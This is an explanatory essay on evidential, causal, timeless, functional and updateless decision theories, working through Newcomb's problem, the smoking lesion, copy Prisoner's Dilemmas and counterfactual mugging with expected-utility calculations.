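# Timeless decision theory and the question of universal values

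## The decision problems and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a program, should act when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that its own reasoning carries out. Functional decision theory is a later academic statement of the same idea. Some people reason that if decisions belong to an abstract computation and not to any one agent, then values do too, and all sufficiently wise agents would come to share them. The question is whether a theory of how agents should decide implies anything about what they should all want. Answering it requires knowing what a decision theory takes as given and what it produces, which is easiest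 to see in the two older theories that Yudkowsky hoped to improve on.

### Expected utility

Both of the older theories describe what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers can track money, other people's welfare or the survival of a particular oak tree. Both theories describe what the agent believes by probabilities. A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before a piece of evidence comes in, and conditioning is the standard way of revising it afterwards: the new probability of S, once the agent has learned E, is

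P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E).

The expected utility of an act is then an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o).

The agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest. Nearly all the trouble lies in the small word "if".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the need for the theory with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He is using the principle of dominance, under which one should choose an act that has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Studying makes passing more likely, so a proper calculation has to use the probability of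 passing if he studies and the probability if he does not.

There are two ways to understand those probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. That is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss doesn't cause the second result. An act can likewise be evidence of a state of the world without causing it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts both evidential and causal connections, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only causal ones. Evidence and causation usually go together in everyday choices, so philosophers have had to invent cases where an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

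### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of both boxes are fixed.

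| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT reads "if" as ordinary conditioning:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum up EDT with the slogan "Choose the action with the best news value." With dollars standing for utility, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and with these sums of money it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

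Conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. An agent already certain that it will take both boxes cannot use this formula to calculate the value of taking only one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent with a sufficiently extreme prior about its own behaviour can end up doing anything.

To state CDT precisely it helps to draw a causal graph, in which each node is something that can take different values and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. MacDermott and colleagues use a small one for Newcomb's problem:

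```
          predisposition
            /        \
           v          v
      decision     prediction
            \        /
             v      v
             utility
```

The agent's predisposition to take one box or two influences both its decision and the prediction, which together determine the payoff. No arrow runs from the decision to the prediction, but learning that the agent took one box still gives evidence about the predisposition, and through it about the prediction. Conditioning on the decision follows this path, back along the arrow to the predisposition and then forward along the arrow to the prediction.

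An intervention works differently. It sets a node to a chosen value from outside, removes the arrows that lead into that node, and recalculates only what lies downstream. An intervention on the decision cuts it off from the predisposition, so the probabilities for the prediction stay as they were and only the utility changes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(a) marks an intervention that sets the decision to a, and CDT becomes

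EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The CDT agent therefore gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, whatever p is and whatever the prediction was.

The idea predates the graphs. In a 1972 letter, published as *Letter to David Lewis*, Stalnaker (1980) proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". He wrote that an act may be evidence for a desirable state, but "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform it. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later avoided such conditionals and instead averaged over hypotheses about what the agent's act can and cannot influence. All these versions recommend taking both boxes.

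People who favour one box point out that one-boxers generally leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. CDT's defenders don't dispute this, but usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky gives their comparison that a superintelligence might just as well pay people to believe that the sky is green. He and Soares answer that the comparison is unfair, because the predictor pays according to what it expects an agent to do, however the agent arrives at the choice. A predictor who paid only those who picked their acts in alphabetical order would be rewarding a method of deciding, which Newcomb's predictor does not do.

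This answer has some force, but it doesn't refute CDT. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, and still hold that taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. The disagreement is then over whether a theory of rationality should assess the single act or the kind of agent who performs it. A perfect predictor wouldn't settle this disagreement, since the two-boxer can still point out that the agent would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some philosophers also contest the standard reading of CDT. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box if the model of the decision includes how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act.

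### The smoking lesion

EDT looks like the better way to get rich in Newcomb's problem, but philosophers most often challenge it with the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking does no harm, and a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. In an early version from a 1980 book by Skyrms, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the lesion makes people take in more cholesterol. Skyrms thinks a man who knew this would be a fool to refuse Eggs Benedict in the hope of not having the lesion. Skyrms also mentions the statistician R. A. Fisher's old suggestion that smoking and lung cancer might share a genetic cause.

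In Yudkowsky and Soares's numerical version of the smoking problem, cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1,000 units of utility to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. In their model, the people who smoke are exactly those who have the lesion, so the expected utilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, refraining is worth 990,000 and smoking 11,000, so the agent refrains. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1,000 whatever the chance of cancer, so the agent smokes. This time nearly everyone sides with CDT, because refraining avoids evidence of the lesion but does not remove the lesion itself.

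This counts against EDT less than it may seem. Its defenders reply, in what is known as the tickle defence, that if the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. An agent following this version of EDT smokes, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also find the case itself confused, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so the correlation that worries the agent would not exist, and because the agent has to choose without knowing its own desires.

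Their stronger case against EDT is a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But payers have termites just as often as refusers do, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they get the letter. This case involves no hidden desire that the agent could notice.

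Nozick, using examples with the same structure, challenged anyone who would take one box and yet smoke to explain how the two cases differ. In both, the state of the world is already fixed and the act is only a sign of it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an influential statement of CDT in 1978, held that there is no difference. Yudkowsky replies with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept, which is to ask what the agent would commit itself to in advance. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would commit itself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in. It would see no point in committing itself not to smoke, because that commitment would have no effect on the lesion. Timeless decision theory starts from the fact that the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent reasons, whereas the lesion does not.

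### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The same conflict arises without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) defines the game only by the order of its payoffs, so we can use the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the first player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric for the second player.

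| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| First player defects | 3 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues describe a version in which the other player is an exact copy of the first. Both players run identical source code, and the first player knows it. The code will produce the same choice for both players, but the first player can find out which choice only by making it.

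An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence that the copy chooses the same. It therefore compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the copy's cooperating and holds it fixed, because its choice cannot affect what happens in the other room. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of p, so the CDT agent defects. Its copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

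Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. But the copy makes the oddity of CDT's calculation easier to see. The agent considers a case in which it cooperates and its copy defects, although it knows that two runs of the same program on the same input must give the same output. CDT's defenders accept this. They hold that the agent's cooperation is evidence that its copy cooperates too, but that it has no effect on anything in the other room.

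### Values as an input

In all of these cases the two theories use the same utilities but different probabilities. Both formulas contain the same U(o) and differ only in whether the agent conditions on its act or intervenes on it. Altair treats the utility function as a separate part of the agent, which the decision algorithm needs but does not supply. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, wrote that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value". In his account, they differ over the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts.

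Representation theorems, which connect preferences with utilities, do not determine what an agent values either. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then there are a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities match those preferences. Transitivity, for example, requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both an agent who cares only about itself and one who cares about everybody can meet these conditions.

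An agent's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on its utility function as well as its decision theory. Suppose a CDT agent cares about the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4, mutual defection 2, and either mixed result 3. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3 + p and defecting 2 + p, so the agent cooperates, whether it faces a copy or a stranger. A selfish EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, but it does so for its own 2 points and places no value on the copy's. Observing that an agent cooperates with its copy therefore doesn't show whether its values or its decision theory led it to do so.

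How an agent should choose, given its values, is a separate question from which values it should have. EDT and CDT are rival answers to the first question. Even critics who complain that CDT agents end up poor are assuming that the agents wanted the money. Someone who argues from a new decision theory to universal values is using an answer to the first question to settle the second, which requires a further premise.

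## Deciding as the output of a computation

An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion. Gibbard and Harper thought no consistent agent could do both. Yudkowsky outlined the theory in a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). His one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and the rest of the sentence extends this to every other place where the same computation runs, including inside a simulation. His explanation starts with arithmetic and then turns to decisions.

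### A node for an unknown result

Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators, sets both to work out 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer inspects both completely before they leave, but doesn't do the multiplication herself. If she later hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

This is awkward to represent in an ordinary causal graph. Under the standard rules, if neither of two events causes the other, learning about one should tell the engineer nothing more about the other once she knows all their common causes and none of their common effects. For example, if she reads a letter before someone copies it into two envelopes, opening one envelope tells her nothing new about the other. But even though she knows everything about the physical origin of the calculators, seeing one display would still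 tell her something about the other. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another common parent, which stands for the unknown result of 123 × 456.

His 2010 paper gives a numerical example of the error caused by leaving this node out. Suppose one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both computing 678 × 987, and a reliable source has said that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Someone who thinks the two answers are equally likely should assign a 50% probability to both calculators showing 669,186. A graph without the extra node assigns this only 25%. It also assigns 25% to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, though nobody sensible would pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 in that case.

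The engineer's uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Yudkowsky calls the value of the new node the "Platonic output" of the computation. He claims that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, but denies making a philosophical claim about whether computations exist outside the physical world. He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. "Multiply by three" is an algorithm, and its output varies with its input. A computation such as 678 × 987 has its inputs already specified, so it can have only one output.

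After putting the results of "Platonic computations" into the graph, Yudkowsky took the "if" in the expected utility formula to refer to one of them. The agent asks what would happen if the computation that produces its decision had a certain output, rather than if its body moved in a certain way. The theory is timeless in the sense that this computation has no date, just as 678 × 987 equals 669,186 regardless of when each calculator shows the answer. A predictor may have simulated the agent yesterday and the agent may be deciding today, but both carry out the same computation, so its output can affect both events without any influence travelling into the past.

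### The procedure

A TDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation, with a node for the output of its own decision computation and arrows from that node to whatever depends on the output.
2. It conditions on the starting state of the computation, which includes its beliefs, its preferences and the program it runs.
3. For each available act, it intervenes on the output node, sets it to that act, and recalculates everything downstream.
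4. It works out the expected utility in each case and returns the act for which this is highest.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes the procedure only in words, because he wanted to add further steps before stating it formally. The 2009 post has a formula, which in the notation used so far is

TDT = argmax over a of Σ U(o) × P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe).

"Argmax" picks the act a for which the sum is highest, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o, as before. The arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", and the agent evaluates it by intervening on the output node. "Rest of universe" covers what the agent knows apart from its output, including its starting state. "This computation" is the computation evaluating the formula. The agent therefore needs a way to refer to its own output, but doesn't need to know in advance what the output is.

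*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another 2009 post by Yudkowsky, explains why the agent has to intervene on the output node instead of assuming a value for it and drawing conclusions. Suppose act 6 is worth 6 and act 7 is worth 7. The agent has already evaluated act 7 and now considers act 6. It knows that it always picks the best act, so it infers that if it picked act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, but its conclusion is false. Intervening prevents this error by cutting the arrows into the output node, so that imagining a different output implies nothing about what caused it.

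### Newcomb's problem with a simulation

To make the predictor's method explicit, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy who runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., run the copy through the choice, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. He knows his state at 7 a.m., so we can leave it out of the graph:

```
        output of Andy's computation
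             /               \
            v                 v
     copy's choice      Andy's choice
            |             at 8 a.m.
            v                 |
      opaque box              |
             \               /
              v             v
                   payoff
```

Andy's choice and the copy's choice both depend on the output node, and so do the contents of the box. If Andy sets the output to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put the million in, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", the box is empty and he leaves with $1,000. He therefore takes one box.

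If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the arrow from the output to the prediction has a probability of 0.99. Yudkowsky and Soares then get the same figures as for EDT, and these favour taking one box. The EDT agent has to reason back from its act to its predisposition, whereas the TDT agent reasons only forward from the output.

A predictor does not need an exact copy of Andy to predict his answer. It might find a shortcut, as the mathematician Gauss did when, as a schoolboy, he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Or it might run many simulations in rooms with walls of different colours and find that the colour makes no difference. Yudkowsky admits that drawing an arrow from a computation to an imperfect prediction of it is somewhat ad hoc, since causal graphs were not designed to represent relations between mathematical claims.

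Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent that is nearly sure it will take one box, and therefore nearly sure that the box is full, still has no reason to take both. To consider taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that its decision computation returns "both boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty. It therefore never compares the two acts while assuming that the box is full in both cases.

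Yudkowsky's main complaint about CDT is that its followers treat themselves as special cases. He imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only one box, he correctly infers that it holds a million dollars, but on his own turn he switches to a graph in which the choice and the contents are unconnected. Suppose the predictor filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games, so Bob thinks it is 63% likely to be full. He would take both boxes and also bet $100, at 5-for-1, that the box is full, and he would lose the bet. Bob can avoid this if he knows in advance that he will take both boxes, but then he has to change his predictions whenever he wants to try taking one.

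A causal decision theorist can answer that the right test is to have something unknown to the predictor press the one-box button for Bob. Bob would then get nothing, just as he expected. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the dispute, because the theories disagree about the consequences of choices that the agent doesn't make. He argues for intervening on the output because it lets an agent use the same graph for itself and for others, and because agents who reason this way get more money.

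### Copies, voters and strangers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, both players' acts are downstream of the same output node. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so it cooperates. The outcomes worth 3 and 0 don't enter the calculation, because they would require one computation to have two different outputs. If the agent faces a stranger whose reasoning has no connection with its own, the stranger's act isn't downstream of the node. The agent then treats the probability that the stranger cooperates as fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would.

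Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to groups. Ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all know that the others follow CDT, and none has a prior reason to expect the rest to vote, nobody votes. If they all reason alike in the way TDT describes, voting is worth $999,000 to each of them and not voting is worth nothing, so they vote. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the agents don't vote out of altruism. Each agent cares about the others' choices only because they affect its own winnings.

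TDT agents don't do best in every game. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. A person submits a program to play against TDT programs that know its source code. Each TDT program is as likely to meet another TDT program as to meet the submitted one. If the person submits a CDT program, which always defects, a TDT program's expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating (half of 5 plus half of 0) and 1 from defecting. The TDT program therefore cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT program would have gotten 5.

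Yudkowsky replied that the example is outside the class of problems he designed the theory for. In those problems, other parties respond to what the agent decides, but in this example they respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. The restriction is principled, but it excludes many bargaining problems. He listed who moves first in such negotiations as an open problem.

### Predictors that simulate and predictors that read genes

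In the smoking lesion, a TDT agent conditions on its starting state, which includes a utility function that values smoking, so it already has whatever evidence its desires give about the lesion. Its output node has an arrow to smoking but none to the lesion or to cancer. If c is the probability of cancer given the starting state, refraining is worth (1 − c) × 1,000,000 and smoking is worth 1,000 more, so the agent smokes.

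This resembles the tickle defence of EDT, but an EDT agent who uses that defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The TDT agent doesn't, because knowing its starting state removes only the correlation between smoking and cancer. Andy's choice and his copy's choice stay correlated, just as inspecting the two calculators leaves their displays correlated.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that an agent that cannot observe its own utility function is outside the theory as he had formulated it. Yudkowsky and Soares later handled this case by giving the agent two possible utility functions, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it, and a separate output node for each. The lesion determines which of the two computations controls the agent's body, and the computations can have different outputs because they start from different preferences. An agent that has the lesion but doesn't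 know it finds that smoking is better by p × 1,000, where p is its probability of having the lesion.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper describes a similar case, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. But chewing gum lowers the death rate, from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among non-carriers. In his model, carriers run one decision computation and non-carriers run another. A carrier who thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably lack the gene" is imagining that her output changes while the other carriers' output stays the same, even though they all run the same computation. If that computation returned "avoid gum", all the carriers would avoid it, more of them would die, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good health.

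We can now separate two kinds of predictor that may have equally good records. Suppose Newcomb's predictor never models the agent at all, but tests for a gene found in 99% of people who take one box and 1% of people who take both. The predictor fills the box for anyone who has the gene. The gene then affects the contents of the box, and it affects the agent's choice by influencing which computation the agent runs. It doesn't affect what that computation returns, and the contents of the box are not downstream of the output:

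```
            gene          output of the agent's computation
           /    \                   /
          v      v                 v
   opaque box     agent's choice
```

An intervention on the output leaves the probability of a full box where it was, so the TDT agent takes both boxes and gains $1,000. Against a predictor who simulates it, the same agent takes one. A CDT agent takes both boxes in either case, and an EDT agent who conditions only on its act takes one in either case. (As with the smoking lesion, the gene could keep its record only if most people decided in some other way, because TDT agents with the gene would take both boxes.)

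A TDT agent must therefore know how a prediction works as well as how often it is right. Yudkowsky offers a partial test. If the agent has inspected its own program and everything else it can find, and its choice still correlates with a past act that neither causes it nor results from it, then the remaining common parent must be the unknown output of the agent's computation. In practice, an agent could rarely be sure it had inspected everything, and a predictor might use both genes and simulation.

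### Controlling a fixed fact

The output of a fully specified computation is a mathematical fact, and it seems odd that anyone could control one. In 1974, the writer Martin Gardner made this problem clearer with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box is also transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor has written down a prime only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Gardner remarked that no act of will can make a composite number prime.

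Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change a decision either. Something changes when it has different values at different times, like an egg that is whole at seven and broken at eight. A decision has only one value, and so does the output of the computation behind it. The agent determines this value by doing the reasoning that produces it, but never changes it. In Gardner's case, the agent's output also determines which number the predictor wrote down, but not whether any given number is prime.

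Agents can have this kind of control in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky describes a world without it, where hidden machinery pushes events back to the plot of an alien author's novel whatever the characters decide. In an ordinary deterministic world, which has no such machinery, the laws of physics fix the outcome through the agent's deliberation, and a different conclusion would have come with a different outcome.

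A deterministic agent can reach only one conclusion, so all but one of the worlds it compares are impossible. Conditionals about such worlds are called counterpossibles because their "if" clauses are logically impossible. The agent doesn't know which worlds are impossible until it decides, so it can still reason about all of them, much as mathematicians could reason about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false before anyone had proved it true. Yudkowsky thinks the CDT agent is worse off because, in Newcomb's problem, it imagines Andy and his copy choosing differently even though it can already see that this is impossible.

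Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT needs something similar. In a deterministic world only one physical act is possible, but a CDT agent still has to imagine performing the others. They therefore argue that any principled objection to controlling a function's output applies equally to controlling one's own body. I think this refutes the charge that TDT agents must believe in magic, but the two cases still differ. Pearl worked out how to recover causal relations from observation and experiment, while Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done this for logical dependence.

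### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the central idea and states it in terms of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, which is their term for logical dependence. Their formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and E[V | …] is the expected utility under the intervention. G is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the act that the agent returns, while inside the do() it is a node in the agent's model that stands for that act. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way without an infinite regress.

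Unlike TDT, FDT takes the graph as given. The 2009 posts tried to derive the need for a logical node from the rules of causal graphs, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares leave the construction of G as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Critics have also pressed them on whether a correct graph always exists.

The other difference is in how FDT handles observations. In FDT, x appears only in the name of the node. When an agent observes something new, it intervenes on a different node, the one for what its function returns given that observation, instead of conditioning on the observation. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees it full. An FDT agent who sees a full box intervenes on its output for the input "full". If it would take both boxes when the second is empty,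 an output of "one box" is worth $990,010 and an output of "both boxes" is worth $11,000, so it takes only the second box and leaves the $1,000, even though it can see that the million is already there.

TDT can reach some of these verdicts without giving up conditioning. In a case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $100 after they arrive. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying, so the driver would predict that it won't pay and leave it in the desert. A TDT agent pays. The rescue depends on the agent's output, and the agent recalculates everything that depends on its output, even if it already knows what happened, so it concludes that if its output were "don't pay", it would still be in the desert.

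The agent conditions on facts elsewhere in the graph, without recalculating them, and then chooses. If it has seen a fair coin land tails, for example, its output has no influence on the coin, so the agent ignores every world in which the coin landed heads. It does so even if a predictor in those worlds would have rewarded it for what it is about to do after tails. Before the toss, the agent would have wanted to count those worlds. Agents that follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory do count them, because they choose a policy without first conditioning on what they have seen.

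## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Wei Dai first described what later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon, so he put together an alternative from ideas that forum members were already discussing.

### Programs that call the agent

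Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that must choose an output, Y. The program has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, which contains all its memories and sensory input. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

To compare Y with another output Z, the agent works out what depends on the choice. If it chooses Y, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y instead of Z and may run differently. The choice can also affect programs that never call S, such as one with a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of it. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S running inside it, so his agent needs no separate account of physical causes.

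The agent may not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on. An execution history is a record of everything that happens when one of these programs runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories, with one history for each program. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the expected utility of returning Y on input X:

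EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a combination of execution histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run in that way if the agent returned Y on receiving X. Dai attributes these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" and does not specify how it would work. The agent calculates this sum for every possible output and returns the output with the highest sum.

The agent's designer supplies both the list of programs and the utility function. Dai would by default extend the list to all mathematical structures, but the designer would still have to supply preferences over them. A commenter on his post compared the decision algorithm to engineering software, which can calculate how a building will behave from its plan and the laws of mechanics, but whose results are of no use to anyone if the plan is random.

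### Weights instead of updating

If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, its utility function is a weighted sum:

U = w1 × U1(E1) + w2 × U2(E2) + …

The weights add up to 1 and serve as a prior, but the agent never revises them. It still responds to evidence, because the input X determines which calls to S it is deciding about. Programs that never call S with input X, and don't depend on the output in any other way, run identically whatever the agent returns. They add the same amount to every option's expected utility, so they can't change which option is best. An agent that updates would set the probabilities of these programs to zero and scale up the rest. Scaling multiplies every option's expected utility by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking either.

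Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which all have the same weight. Suppose the first ball was red. Half of the orders begin with a red ball, and only in these does the program call S with the history "red". The second ball is also red in four ninths of them. The agent's answer q therefore affects its expected score only through

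1/2 × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)],

which is highest when q = 4/9. Someone who updated on the first draw would give the same answer. Updating would replace the factor of 1/2 with 1, but the best value of q is the same in both cases.

The name "updateless" can therefore mislead, because a UDT agent's behaviour still depends on what it observes. In most ordinary problems, it does what an updating agent would do.

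### Counterfactual mugging

The two kinds of agent behave differently when the agent's output still affects a program that the evidence seems to rule out. Dai's example is counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks for the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor works out whether the agent would have handed over the money after heads, and if so, gives the agent $10,000. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

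The table shows the agent's final balance if the predictor makes no mistakes.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay after heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Agent would refuse after heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that updates on heads looks only at the first column of results and refuses, because keeping $100 is better than having nothing. A UDT agent compares the averages and pays. In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the forum member cousin_it explained that such an agent does not notice which of the two worlds it is in. It keeps the original weights of both worlds and checks what its decision implies in each.

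The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than chance. If it is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying is worth 50 + 5,000q and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

Agents that refuse to pay after the toss may still wish they had committed to paying. An EDT agent would commit at any time before it learned how the coin landed, if it thought its choice and the prediction were strongly correlated. A CDT agent would commit only before the predictor had examined it, as in Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent does not need to commit, because it makes the same choice before and after the toss.

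The agent pays the stranger because paying raises its own average balance across heads and tails, not out of generosity. Its utility function counts its balance in both branches. An agent with indexical values, which cared only about the branch it found itself in, would not have this reason to pay.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes these theories from TDT by which problems are fair to each kind of agent. A problem is fair to a TDT agent that updates if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually receives. For an updateless agent, the payoff can depend on what it would do given any input, including ones it never receives. Counterfactual mugging is fair only in this wider sense.

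### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai described a flaw in his original theory, which he now calls UDT1. Suppose a reliable source tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to work out what returning A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that copy 2 returns B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 returns B, then both options are worth $10, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

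McAllister's formula can solve this problem, because M can give different probabilities for different inputs. Copy 1 could be certain that the copies will win if it returns A and lose if it returns B, while copy 2 is certain of the reverse. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they win, as both expected. But someone would have to put this asymmetry into M just for this case, and the theory doesn't explain where it would come from.

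Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent compare policies before considering its input. In this problem, a policy specifies what to do on seeing the number 1 and what to do on seeing the number 2, so there are four possible policies.

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Both copies go through the same list and break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the first of the two best policies. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy f is

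EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run in the way described by E if the agent implemented f. The agent finds the policy f* for which this is highest, and on receiving X returns f*(X). The calculation doesn't involve X, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it.

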